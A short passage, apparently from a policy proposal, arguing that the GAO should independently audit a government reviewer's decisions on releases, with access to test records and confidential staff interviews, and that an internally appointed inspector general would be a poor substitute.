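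Someone outside the executive branch should also check the reviewer. The GAO works for Congress and could re-examine a few randomly chosen releases each year, including some that drew no objection. It should have access to the test records and be able to interview staff without their managers present. An inspector general appointed by the reviewer and supported by a handful of auditors would be a poor substitute.
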